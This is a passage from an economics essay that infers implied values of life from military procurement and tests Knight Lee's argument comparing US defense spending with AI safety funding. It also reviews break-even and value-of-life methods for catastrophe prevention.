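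In an invented example, an agency picks a route that costs $6 million more but spares 100 homes, so it is willing to pay at least $60,000 per home. Elsewhere it refuses to pay $9 million to spare 100 similar homes, so its limit is below $90,000. Many choices like these narrow the range and show whether the agency is consistent. They reveal a rule that the agency behaves as if it follows, even if no official ever had that rule in mind. A defense budget provides much less evidence, because Congress passes one a year, seldom specifies the alternatives it rejected, and doesn't know how many deaths any of them would have averted.

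Military equipment decisions are closer to the freeway case. Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, traces the value of a statistical life to the Cold War. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term in 1968, but his student Jack Carlson had already studied what the Air Force would pay to save pilots. According to Conversable Economist's *The Origins of the Value of a Statistical Life Concept* (2014), the Air Force expected to spend $80 million designing an ejection system for the B-58 bomber. Carlson allowed for cost overruns and upkeep, assumed the system would save one to three lives a year, and concluded that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at at least $1.17 million to $9.0 million.

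Carlson also studied the Air Force's instructions on when pilots should eject from a damaged plane and when they should try to land it. These implied a value of at least $270,000 per life. Both results can be true because they are lower limits, and an Air Force that valued a pilot's life at $10 million would have made both choices. The B-58 estimate still spans a factor of almost eight, even though it covers one piece of equipment with one main purpose. Carlson suspected that some of the money also bought morale, by showing crews that their commanders valued them.

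A more recent case separates average from marginal costs unusually well. During the war on terror, the US Army replaced lightly armored vehicles with medium ones, and later replaced many of those with heavily armored ones. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (Rohlfs and Sullivan 2013) compared deaths in units with different mixes of vehicles, and *Evaluating the Tradeoffs Between Dollars Spent and Lives Saved in Military Settings* (Kniesner, Leeth and Sullivan 2013) summarizes the results. A three-year deployment cost about $143,000 for a light vehicle, $345,000 for a medium one and $780,000 for a heavy one. In infantry units, replacing light vehicles with medium ones cost $1 million to $2 million per life saved. Replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones, part of a program that cost about $50 billion across all the services, did not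 appreciably reduce deaths in any type of unit.

An analyst who treated the two changes as one purchase would miss this. Going from light to heavy costs about three times as much per vehicle as going from light to medium, and saves about the same number of lives. More than two-thirds of the money would save almost nobody, but the combined purchase would still look like good value because the average for infantry would be roughly $3 million to $6 million per life, below the study's limit of $7.5 million for a worthwhile program.

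The Army may have expected its heavy vehicles to save many more lives than they did, so buying them doesn't show that it valued lives without limit. Engineering tests had shown the vehicles to be safer, and other studies credited them with saving thousands of lives. If officials expected $50 billion to save 5,000 people, they were willing to pay $10 million for each. Kniesner and colleagues suggest that the armor saved fewer lives than expected because people adapted to it. Attackers may have switched from planting roadside bombs to targeting soldiers outside their vehicles, and some units used the new vehicles in place of tanks. The calculation also leaves out any effect on the success of missions, and it counts only deaths, although the Army averaged 266 combat injuries a month and 34 deaths.

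Soldiers' own choices give another value. Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues (2021) studied how 430,000 US soldiers responded to reenlistment bonuses and the risk of being killed. They estimated that the soldiers valued their lives at $500,000 to $900,000, about a tenth of typical estimates for civilian workers. This estimate reflects the pay soldiers accept for danger, which may be much less than the government would spend to protect them.

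*Reducing Risks in Wartime Through Capital-Labor Substitution* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2015) estimates what it cost the American government in the Second World War to save one more soldier's life without achieving less in battle. Tanks were expensive, but a division with more tanks and fewer troops exposed fewer people to enemy fire. The study used records on all 67 American divisions that fought on the Western Front, comparing armored, infantry and airborne divisions and adjusting for terrain, weather and enemy strength. In 2009 dollars, saving one more life cost at most $500,000 in infantry divisions and $2 million to $6 million in armored divisions. Young men at the time valued their own lives at about $1 million to $2 million.

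These estimates vary a lot with the statistical method. In some versions the Army appears to put a negative value on gaining ground, which suggests that the adjustment for success in battle is incomplete. But if the main results are right, the Army could have saved more lives for the same money by moving some tanks from the armored divisions to the infantry. That would mean the Army did not equalize the marginal cost of saving a life across its own units in one war, which makes it hard to believe that Congress does so across a trillion-dollar budget.

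In 1943 the Army cut the standard armored division from 390 tanks to 263 and from 14,643 troops to 10,937. Rohlfs and colleagues estimate that this greatly reduced costs with little increase in deaths, and they think the Army had come to see the larger division as a mistake. If so, the $2 million to $6 million figure reflects a planning error rather than a belief that a tank crew's lives were worth several times as much as an infantry squad's.

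## Do comparisons with AI safety spending survive the choices?

Knight Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* is the clearest attempt to judge AI safety spending by the size of a defense budget. Lee posted it in April 2025 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing the dangers of advanced AI, and addressed it to policymakers. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Lee mostly writes about alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

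Lee compares about $800 billion a year of US military spending with $0.1 billion for AI safety, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. Lee argues that a policymaker who spends 8,000 times less on AI safety must also believe that the risk is 8,000 times smaller. Lee then assumes that the military dangers facing a powerful country are equivalent to at most an 8 percent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one in ten people. Dividing 8 percent by 8,000 gives 0.001 percent, so anyone who defends the two budgets must supposedly think that an AI catastrophe of that size has at most a 0.001 percent chance of happening.

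Most forecasts are far higher. Lee cites a forecasting tournament, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, in which the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100. The median was about 6 percent among experts in other fields and 2.1 percent among forecasters with strong records, and a survey of the public gave 5 percent. Lee also cites a 2022 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median rose to 10 percent when the question covered only cases where people lost control of AI systems. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question seems to have changed the answer by at least a factor of two. These forecasts also predate ChatGPT, and AI has advanced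 so much since then that they are at best a rough guide to expert opinion.

Lee next asks how sure a policymaker would have to be to believe in a risk of only 0.001 percent. Suppose there is a 0.05 percent chance that further study would convince the policymaker that the risk was at least 2 percent. That chance alone adds 0.0005 × 2 percent = 0.001 percent to the risk the policymaker should believe in today. The policymaker must therefore be at least 99.95 percent sure of never adopting the forecasters' view. This step is sound, and few people could honestly claim that much certainty. The weak step is the earlier one, which infers the 0.001 percent from the budgets.

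### What commenters objected to

One commenter called the letter's opening a non sequitur, because the right ratio of spending on two dangers need not match the ratio of the risks. The commenter also asked where the 0.001 percent came from, and Lee responded by adding the 8 percent assumption in a footnote.

Lee cites no source for the 8 percent, but it isn't outlandish. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of nuclear war work out to 0.05 to 0.25 percent a year, or about 4 to 17 percent over 75 years. But those forecasts cover wars that kill at least 10 million people. The comparable risk, of a war that kills one in ten people (more than 800 million), should be lower.

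A careful government might spend 8,000 times as much on defense as on AI safety because useful defense projects run out much more slowly, even if the last dollar was equally helpful in both. Another commenter was therefore also wrong to say that the budgets show only that military spending is "8000 times more helpful to your goals".

The same commenter pointed out that military spending rewards constituents and makes politicians look good, while AI safety spending serves no obvious political goal. The commenter added that a democracy can end up with this ratio without anyone believing it is right, if more money for the military is easier to agree on, which depends heavily on past budgets. Lee conceded that the letter probably wouldn't persuade politicians with such motives, and noted that some military contractors deliberately hire in many states.

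This objection seriously weakens the letter as an account of what officials believe. It weakens Lee's demand for a justification less, since an official who inherited a budget may still have to defend it. It also changes the arithmetic very little. If half of the $800 billion were for jobs, prestige and other side benefits, the ratio would be 4,000 and the implied AI risk 0.002 percent.

Commenters also doubted that anyone knew how to buy AI safety. One said that the Pentagon can buy more of what it already has, but that "concrete plans translate into a budget" and AI safety had few. Lee replied by imagining a country that learns its enemies have built drone swarms that easily destroy its tanks and aircraft carriers, and whose experts have no proven defense. Lee thinks the country should keep spending a similar amount while it explores every possibility, rather than cut its military budget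 because the problem is confusing. When pressed for a plan, Lee suggested paying for better security at AI companies, safety techniques that are promising but expensive to use, grants to researchers, public education, and a reserve fund. The government could use the fund to compensate workers and businesses if it had to shut down AI systems that they depended on.

The analogy supports spending on research, but not necessarily as much as the country spent before. A country whose tanks are destroyed by drones should stop buying those tanks, but its researchers probably couldn't make good use of the price of a tank fleet in one year. Congress behaves somewhat as Lee recommends. For 2027 the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $92.0 billion more than the president had requested for a group of priorities that includes drones and defenses against them. But the group also includes munitions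 and ships, which the Pentagon already knows how to buy.

Since the letter appeared, funders have found more AI safety projects they want to fund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a charitable grant platform, reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million of grants in its main 2026 round, more than the $14 million to $28 million it had estimated. A much smaller round with $1 million to give received 581 applications and funded 33 projects. This is some evidence that there are projects for more money to fund, although an application doesn't prove that a project is useful. People who can judge projects may also be scarce. One fund on Manifund's list expects to give away $40 million this year with about one full-time employee.

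The most worrying objection was that more money might speed AI up instead of making it safer. Lee's reply treats safety as a race against capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. By Lee's figures, the world spent $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion a year on alignment and between $200 billion and more than $600 billion on capabilities. If the letter led to an extra $1 billion for each, alignment funding would grow by five to ten times its size, while capabilities funding would grow by half a percent at most. This is a good answer to the worry that alarmed governments would also fund capabilities, but it doesn't address the possibility that safety research itself makes AI more capable, which wouldn't show up as capabilities spending.

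The defense budget also does not have to be the standard for consistency. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) made this point about a calculation that values a statistical life at $10 million and therefore values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person. The reader noted that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less. A government that used those charities as its standard might decide that it was overspending on defense and that AI safety should compete with malaria nets for the money.

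### Matching the risk to the mission share

Lee attributes the whole military budget to catastrophic risk. Counting only the spending on a single mission gives a much smaller ratio of military to AI safety spending. Kavanagh estimates that competition with China costs $260 billion a year, which is 2,600 times Lee's $100 million figure for AI safety. Dividing 8 percent by 2,600 gives an implied AI risk of 0.003 percent. CBO's $95 billion for nuclear forces is 950 times Lee's figure, which gives an implied risk of 0.008 percent.

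These results are too high if the mission covers only part of the 8 percent. Nuclear forces don't prevent every kind of military catastrophe, so an analyst who counts only their cost should count only the risk they address. The last column shows what happens if each mission covers the same fraction of the risk as of the money:

| Spending | Billions of dollars a year | Ratio to $0.1 billion | Implied AI risk if the mission covers all of the 8% | Implied AI risk if it covers a proportional part |
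|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget, Lee's figure | 800 | 8,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Competition with China | 260 | 2,600 | 0.003% | 0.001% |
| Nuclear forces | 95 | 950 | 0.008% | 0.001% |

In the last column, the mission share cancels out. Nuclear forces receive 12 percent of the $800 billion and are assigned 12 percent of the 8 percent risk, or about 1 percent. Dividing that by 950 gives 0.001 percent again. Choosing a mission share therefore changes Lee's result only if the mission's share of the risk differs from its share of the budget.

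Nuclear forces probably do cover more, because very few military events could kill 800 million people and nearly all of them involve nuclear weapons. If nuclear war accounted for 6 of the 8 percentage points, the implied AI risk would be 0.006 percent. Competition with China is harder to place. A conventional war over Taiwan would kill far fewer than one in ten people, but one that turned nuclear might kill that many. That war would fall under both missions, so dividing its risk between them is as arbitrary as dividing the cost of a bomber.

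### Remaining risk and removed risk

The 8 percent is also a problem because it describes the risk a heavily armed country still faces, not the risk its forces remove. Lee's division gives 0.001 percent whether American forces lower the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 from 40 percent to 8 percent, removing 32 percentage points, or from 9 percent to 8 percent, removing 1 point.

To match the average cost-effectiveness of these forces, each $0.1 billion a year of AI safety spending would have to remove 32 ÷ 8,000 = 0.004 percentage points of risk in the first case and about 0.0001 points in the other. Both reductions are small if the risk from AI is 5 percent, since even 0.004 points is less than a thousandth of it. But we can't tell from either budget whether AI safety spending reduces risk by even that much.

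The rule for the best budget in the previous section, E = a × P × L, shows what Lee has to assume. In that rule, a measures how strongly the risk responds to spending. Write m for its value in military spending and s for its value in AI safety. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, dividing one rule by the other gives

AI risk = military risk × (AI safety spending ÷ military spending) × (m ÷ s)

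Lee's calculation is this equation without the last term. It is correct if m and s are equal, that is, if a 10 percent increase in either budget would remove the same proportion of the risk it addresses. After the commenters raised this premise, Lee added it in a footnote and called it "very reasonable".

The premise has surprising consequences because the budgets differ so much in size. Suppose both m and s are 0.5, so that a lasting 10 percent increase in spending removes about 5 percent of the risk. For the military, that means spending $80 billion more a year to remove 0.4 of the 8 percentage points. For AI safety, if the risk is 5 percent, it means spending $10 million more a year to remove 0.25 points. An extra $10 million a year, roughly the budget of one small institute, seems unlikely to remove a twentieth of the danger from AI. But even if it were only a thousandth as effective,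 it would remove five times as much risk per dollar as the military increase. Lee could therefore still be right that AI safety is the better buy, even if the premise is badly wrong.

### What counts as AI safety spending

Lee's figure of $0.1 billion is the low end of a worldwide estimate of $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion a year, so the letter compares one government's $800 billion military budget with the whole world's AI safety funding. Lee reports that the US AI Safety Institute, the best-known federal body in the field, had a budget of about $10 million. Using that figure alone would raise the ratio of military to AI safety spending to 80,000 and lower the implied AI risk to 0.0001 percent.

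Comparing the federal government's military budget with its own spending on AI safety makes more sense if the aim is to show that its beliefs are inconsistent. But a government may spend little on a danger because it expects others to pay, just as Little Atlantis bought no defense once Big Atlantis was protecting it. Worldwide spending also matters for deciding how much the government should add, because its next dollar will do less good if philanthropists already pay for the best projects.

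The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to write the center into law and authorize its funding. An authorization permits spending but doesn't supply the money. The defense budget includes some other federal spending on AI safety. According to Manifund, DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation, making awards of about $1.5 million each for university research on understanding and controlling AI systems. An analyst who compared "defense" with "AI safety" would count DARPA's part of the program in both totals.

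HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million. If the institute spread the money over four years, the increase alone would be about $40 million a year, four times the budget Lee gives for its American counterpart.

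The same package includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a center that will use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems. This additional £295 million counts as AI safety only if the term covers using AI to defend against pathogens and hackers, as well as preventing harm from AI systems themselves. Including it brings the total to £415 million, or about $560 million at the same exchange rate.

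Philanthropic giving has grown much faster than either government budget. Manifund's estimates, in millions of dollars, are:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
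| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The total for 2026 is more than 18 times the figure in Lee's letter. Some of the increase comes from different definitions, since the older estimate mainly covered research on the most extreme dangers of advanced AI. Manifund also warns that some grants may appear twice, because some of these funders give money to one another.

The 2026 column consists mostly of forecasts, some of which have been revised. A summer version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By November, Manifund had lowered the first figure to $200 million and raised the second to $64 million. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also an estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published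 a list of them by November 1.

AI companies probably spend more on safety than all of these funders, but the amount is very hard to estimate. Their public gifts are a poor guide to it. OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, and Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. Companies presumably value such gifts at what customers would pay, which may be well above the cost of providing them. Lee estimates that spending on capabilities could be $600 billion a year or more. If companies spent 1 percent of $600 billion on safety, that would be $6 billion, more than ten times the philanthropic total for 2025. The 1 percent is only an assumption, and the true share could be several times larger or smaller.

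### Safety work has other products

Even a company that opened its accounts might not be able to say what it spends on safety. A model that reliably follows instructions is less likely to do something dangerous, and customers will also pay more for it. Companies train their chatbots on people's judgments of which answers are better, a technique that safety researchers helped develop and that made chatbots good enough to sell. Protecting a model from thieves keeps it away from terrorists and protects the company's investment.

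Work that makes an AI model both safer and more useful to customers has a joint cost, and the same definitions apply to it as to military forces. In an invented example, a company spends $100 million making a model reliable and secure. It would spend $70 million of that for its customers even if nobody worried about catastrophe, so the incremental cost of safety is $30 million. A separate program aimed only at preventing catastrophe would cost $80 million. The company could reasonably report any figure from $30 million to $80 million as its safety budget, and its critics would probably choose a different figure than its press office would.

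Funders outside the companies have mixed aims too. HM Treasury says its security package will protect the public, give investors confidence and "help drive adoption across businesses and public services". Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks, including some other than AI. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation's resilience program covers model safety, defenses against biological and computer attacks, and the effects of AI on young people. Schmidt Sciences, one of the smaller funders, supports safety research within a wider program that focuses more on beneficial uses of AI and on accelerating its capabilities.

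The joint products can reduce safety as well as increase it. A technique that makes an AI system more dependable may persuade a company to release it sooner or give it more responsibility. Some of the money would then reduce risk directly but increase it indirectly, much as a new missile can deter an attack but also provoke an arms race. A donor who wants to avoid this can pay for work with little commercial value, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, though good test results can also help sell a product.

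Lee's comparison counts the defense budget at its broadest, including pay, overhead and whatever Congress added for jobs, but counts AI safety at close to its narrowest. A consistent comparison would either apply Lee's AI safety rule to the Pentagon and count only spending whose main purpose was preventing a catastrophe, or apply the Pentagon rule to AI safety and include nearly everything that makes AI systems reliable or secure.

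### Recalculating with narrow and broad totals

A narrow total for AI safety can use the $0.57 billion that philanthropists gave in 2025. A deliberately generous one adds the $1.85 billion that they are expected to give in 2026, the whole British package as if the government spent it in a single year, and $6 billion for companies. This comes to about $8.4 billion. The table gives the ratio of defense spending to AI safety spending for each choice, followed by the AI risk that Lee's method would infer from it:

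| Defense figure | Lee's AI figure, $0.1 billion | Narrow, $0.57 billion | Broad, $8.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's 2026 total, $1,009 billion | 10,090 (0.0008%) | 1,770 (0.005%) | 120 (0.07%) |
| Lee's figure, $800 billion | 8,000 (0.001%) | 1,400 (0.006%) | 95 (0.08%) |
| Competition with China, $260 billion | 2,600 (0.003%) | 460 (0.02%) | 31 (0.3%) |
| Nuclear forces, $95 billion | 950 (0.008%) | 170 (0.05%) | 11 (0.7%) |

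(Every entry keeps the military risk at 8 percent, which probably makes the inferred risks in the bottom two rows too high.)

The inferred risk ranges from 0.0008 percent to 0.7 percent, a factor of almost 900, even though people's beliefs are the same in every entry. This is a good reason not to tell policymakers that their budgets commit them to a particular estimate of the risk, such as 0.001 percent.

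Some entries are more defensible because they treat the two sides alike. Dividing spending on nuclear forces by the narrow total gives a ratio of 170, and both figures count money with a fairly direct connection to catastrophe. Dividing the Pentagon's whole budget by the broad total gives 120. The two ratios are close partly by luck, because the broad total depends heavily on the guess about companies' safety spending. If companies spent 3 percent as much on safety as on capabilities, the second ratio would be about 50.

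The direction of the comparison doesn't depend on these choices. The United States spends more on every defense mission in the table than the whole world spends on AI safety. Even the low figure for nuclear forces, $67 billion a year, is eight times the broad total for AI safety. Every inferred risk is also below 2.1 percent, the lowest forecast Lee cites.

The gap between the inferred risks and the forecasts is less secure, because it also depends on the 8 percent figure for military risk. Raising the bottom right entry to 2.1 percent would require a military risk of about 24 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts don't support a figure that high, but someone who accepted Lundgren's estimate of about 1 percent a year would expect a better than even chance of nuclear war by 2100. Most of the wars in Lundgren's estimate might kill far fewer than one in ten people, so that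 person should use a lower figure for military risk than for nuclear war, though perhaps not as low as 24 percent.

Accounting for timing would strengthen Lee's argument. The 8 percent is a risk over about 75 years, or roughly 0.1 percent a year. If a 5 percent risk from AI were concentrated in the next ten years, it would be about 0.5 percent a year, five times as high as the military risk. Yearly budgets for the next decade should then favor AI safety much more than the century totals suggest. Lee mentions that forecasters might now expect the danger sooner than 2100, but doesn't include this in the calculation.

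### How far the premise can bend

None of these ratios shows that AI safety deserves more money without some assumption about what the money would do. Lee's premise is that equal proportional increases remove equal proportions of risk, and it is useful to ask how wrong it could be before the present budgets looked reasonable. With a military risk of 8 percent and an AI risk of 5 percent, the answers are:

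| Comparison | Ratio | How effective an AI safety increase would have to be, relative to an equal percentage increase in defense, to justify the present ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lee's figures | 8,000 | 1/5,000 |
| Nuclear forces and narrow AI total | 170 | 1/100 |
| Whole budget and broad AI total | 120 | 1/75 |
| Nuclear forces and broad AI total | 11 | 1/7 |

Lee defends the premise by pointing out that doubt about whether money helps isn't enough to justify such large differences. If a 10 percent increase in AI safety spending has a 50 percent chance of removing 10 percent of the risk and otherwise does nothing, the expected reduction is 5 percent, still half the hopeful estimate. For the expected effect to fall to 1/5,000 of that estimate, a skeptic would have to be 99.98 percent sure that the money would be useless.

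This is the strongest part of Lee's case, but it leaves out the possibility of harm. Suppose the skeptic thinks extra spending has a 55 percent chance of removing a certain amount of risk and a 45 percent chance of adding the same amount. The expected effect is then only a tenth of the hopeful estimate, even though the skeptic is far from certain. Reducing it to 1/5,000 of that estimate this way would require the two chances to be almost equal, which would be a strange coincidence, but reducing it to 1/7 would take only a 57 percent chance of helping and a 43 percent chance of harm.

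The hopeful estimate could also be much too high. Lee gets it by assuming that AI risk responds to money about as well as better-understood dangers do. A skeptic could instead believe that safety research helps reliably but only a little, because the outcome depends mostly on how fast companies and governments choose to move. Such a skeptic might put s at 0.01 without being certain that the problem is unsolvable.

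The recent growth in funding is a rough check on the premise but can't refute it, just as a long peace can't show what deterrence achieved. If s were 0.5, the rise from Lee's figure of $0.1–0.2 billion to the $1.85 billion expected this year would have cut the risk from AI by at least two-thirds, provided that nothing else had changed. But AI systems have become much more capable over the same period, and the new money has had little time to work.

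The military side of the comparison is just as uncertain. If the last tenth of the defense budget barely affects the risk of catastrophe, m is close to zero and AI safety looks like a bargain even if its effect is small. But a policymaker could then make the two budgets consistent by cutting defense instead of increasing AI safety spending, an option that Lee's letter doesn't mention. The policymaker could also justify the last tenth by the conventional wars it prevents or the allies and industries it supports, which have little to do with a catastrophe that kills one in ten people.

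With Lee's own figures, AI safety would still be the better buy if the premise were wrong by a factor of a thousand. With like-for-like definitions, that factor falls to about 50. If nuclear forces are compared with everything that might count as AI safety, a tenfold error would reverse the conclusion, and nobody has measured the effect of either kind of spending that precisely.

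## What can be compared without dividing the budget?

Lee's comparison needs a mission share because it starts from a whole defense budget. A mission share is often unnecessary for deciding whether a particular program is worth its cost, or whether the next $10 billion should go to defense or AI safety. An analyst can instead estimate how well a program would have to work to justify its cost, value the lives it might save, compare single-purpose programs, or report a range of costs.

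### How well would the money have to work?

Break-even analysis means calculating how much a program would have to reduce risk to justify its cost. US agencies use it when they can't estimate benefits. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) describes how the Department of Homeland Security used it for a proposed program to control ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that bomb makers can use. The department took the losses from the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and calculated how often similar bombings would have to happen for the program to justify its cost. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* applied break-even analysis to a rule on travel documents at land borders because the data on benefits were inadequate.

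John Mueller, who doubted that nuclear weapons had kept the superpowers at peace, applied the method to homeland security as a whole with Mark Stewart, an infrastructure researcher. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, begin with a formula for the yearly benefit of a security measure:

benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × reduction in risk

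Here the reduction is a proportion of the risk, not a number of percentage points. If the benefit just equals the cost, then

break-even attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (losses per attack × reduction in risk)

By 2009 American governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before September 11, 2001. Mueller and Stewart assumed that the extra money removed 45 percent of the risk, and that older measures and a more alert public removed another 50 percent. They calculated how many attacks there would have to be each year, without any of these protections, for the extra spending to prevent as much damage as it cost. For attacks that each cause $100 million of damage, the number is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 a year. For attacks as costly as those of September 11, which they put at $200 billion, it is a little under one a year. For a nuclear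 bomb in Manhattan, at $5 trillion, it is one every 30 years.

The extra spending would have to stop 750 attacks a year, not 1,667 as they say. The larger figure is the number that would have to occur without the spending, which would stop 45 percent of them. At $100 million each, 750 attacks come to $75 billion. Even 750 is implausible. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) found 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States in the twelve years after September 11, killing 19 people in total.

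Using the increase in spending since 2001 avoids most of the accounting problem, because nearly all of the increase was for fighting terrorism. However, $15 billion of the $75 billion increase is a guess at how much of the growth in intelligence spending went to domestic security. Leaving out that $15 billion would lower the break-even point from 1,667 attacks to 1,333.

The 45 percent is also a guess, but a generous one. Even if the extra money had removed all of the risk, there would have had to be 750 attacks a year without it to justify the spending. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested doubling the value placed on lives lost to terrorism, which would at most halve that number. In a later article, Mueller and Stewart list the objections of other critics, who say that terrorism also undermines trust and openness, which is harder to price.

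A more serious difficulty is that the verdict depends on rare, enormous attacks. Someone who expects a nuclear bomb to explode in an American city every 20 years would conclude that the spending is worthwhile. Mueller and Stewart answer that the money should then go to preventing nuclear terrorism, not to general protection. Mohtadi and Weber (2021), in *Catastrophe and Rational Policy*, found that American counterterrorism policy was rational under one statistical description of the losses. Under another, the largest losses are so extreme that the average is not finite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't work. This problem is presumably worse for nuclear war, because there is no record of past losses on which to base a statistical description.

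Adversaries also adapt. As the National Academies point out, a terrorist who can't get explosives may use a vehicle or a gun. A program can therefore make one kind of attack much rarer and still save fewer lives than the formula implies.

Suppose that Congress is considering adding $10 billion a year to defense or adding the same amount to AI safety. Suppose also that the catastrophe in each case would kill one American in ten, or about 34 million people. At $14.2 million per life, the loss would be about $483 trillion. Either program would break even if it lowered the yearly risk by $10 billion ÷ $483 trillion, which is about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 chance in 48,000. What differs is how much of the existing risk the money would have to remove:

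| Catastrophe | Current yearly risk | Part of the risk that $10 billion a year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, forecasters with strong records | 0.05% | 4% |
| Nuclear war, experts | 0.25% | 0.8% |
| AI, 5% risk spread evenly to 2100 | 0.07% | 3% |
| AI, 5% risk concentrated in the next ten years | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Because the nuclear forecasts include wars that would kill far fewer Americans, the true requirements for defense are higher than the table suggests.

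Ten billion dollars would raise the Pentagon's 2026 total by 1 percent, but it would more than double even the broad $8.4 billion total for AI safety. Doubling a small effort seems more likely to remove 3 percent of a risk than enlarging a huge one by 1 percent. That favors AI safety, as long as researchers could use the money and it didn't speed up the development of dangerous systems.

The defense increment also buys conventional deterrence, help to allies and jobs. If these were worth $6 billion a year, preventing nuclear war would have to justify only the other $4 billion, and the required risk reduction would fall to 0.0008 points. Break-even analysis therefore avoids dividing the cost among purposes only if the analyst can value the other benefits, which may be just as hard.

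### Valuing the lives directly

An analyst who is willing to estimate the risk reduction can calculate the benefit instead of the break-even point. Shulman and Thornley do this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* for a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't count at all. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue instead that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters wouldn't accept.

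One calculation starts from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years. He gives a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war, a 3 percent chance that an engineered pandemic permanently destroys humanity's potential, and a 10 percent chance that AI does. Together these imply about a 1.85 percent chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The calculation assumes that a full-scale nuclear war would kill billions of people, mostly through famine, which some climate researchers doubt.

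Shulman and Thornley's package includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. There are 330 million Americans, and each has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if the catastrophe happens, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7 percent a year. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About $517 billion of this benefit goes to Americans alive today.

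These are cautious choices. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. But the package fails the cost-benefit test if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 points, and there is little evidence that it would achieve 0.1. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. Many people would probably say yes, but they would be relying on intuition.

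The evidence is better for the measures against pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than these measures cost. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent only a fifth of them to achieve that reduction.

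This doesn't help the case for AI safety much, because about $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemized costs is for biological threats. The package includes up to $10 billion for AI over the decade, or $1 billion a year. Philanthropists alone will probably give more than that in 2026. The package could pass the test easily even if its AI part achieved nothing.

### Jones on AI risk

In the January 2025 draft of *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the value of a statistical life to AI alone. He reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of that, or $100,000 per person. This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but it buys safety for all of a person's remaining years. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it would come to between 5 and 10 percent of income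 a year.

The value of a statistical life comes from much smaller risks, typically around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size might not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times larger.

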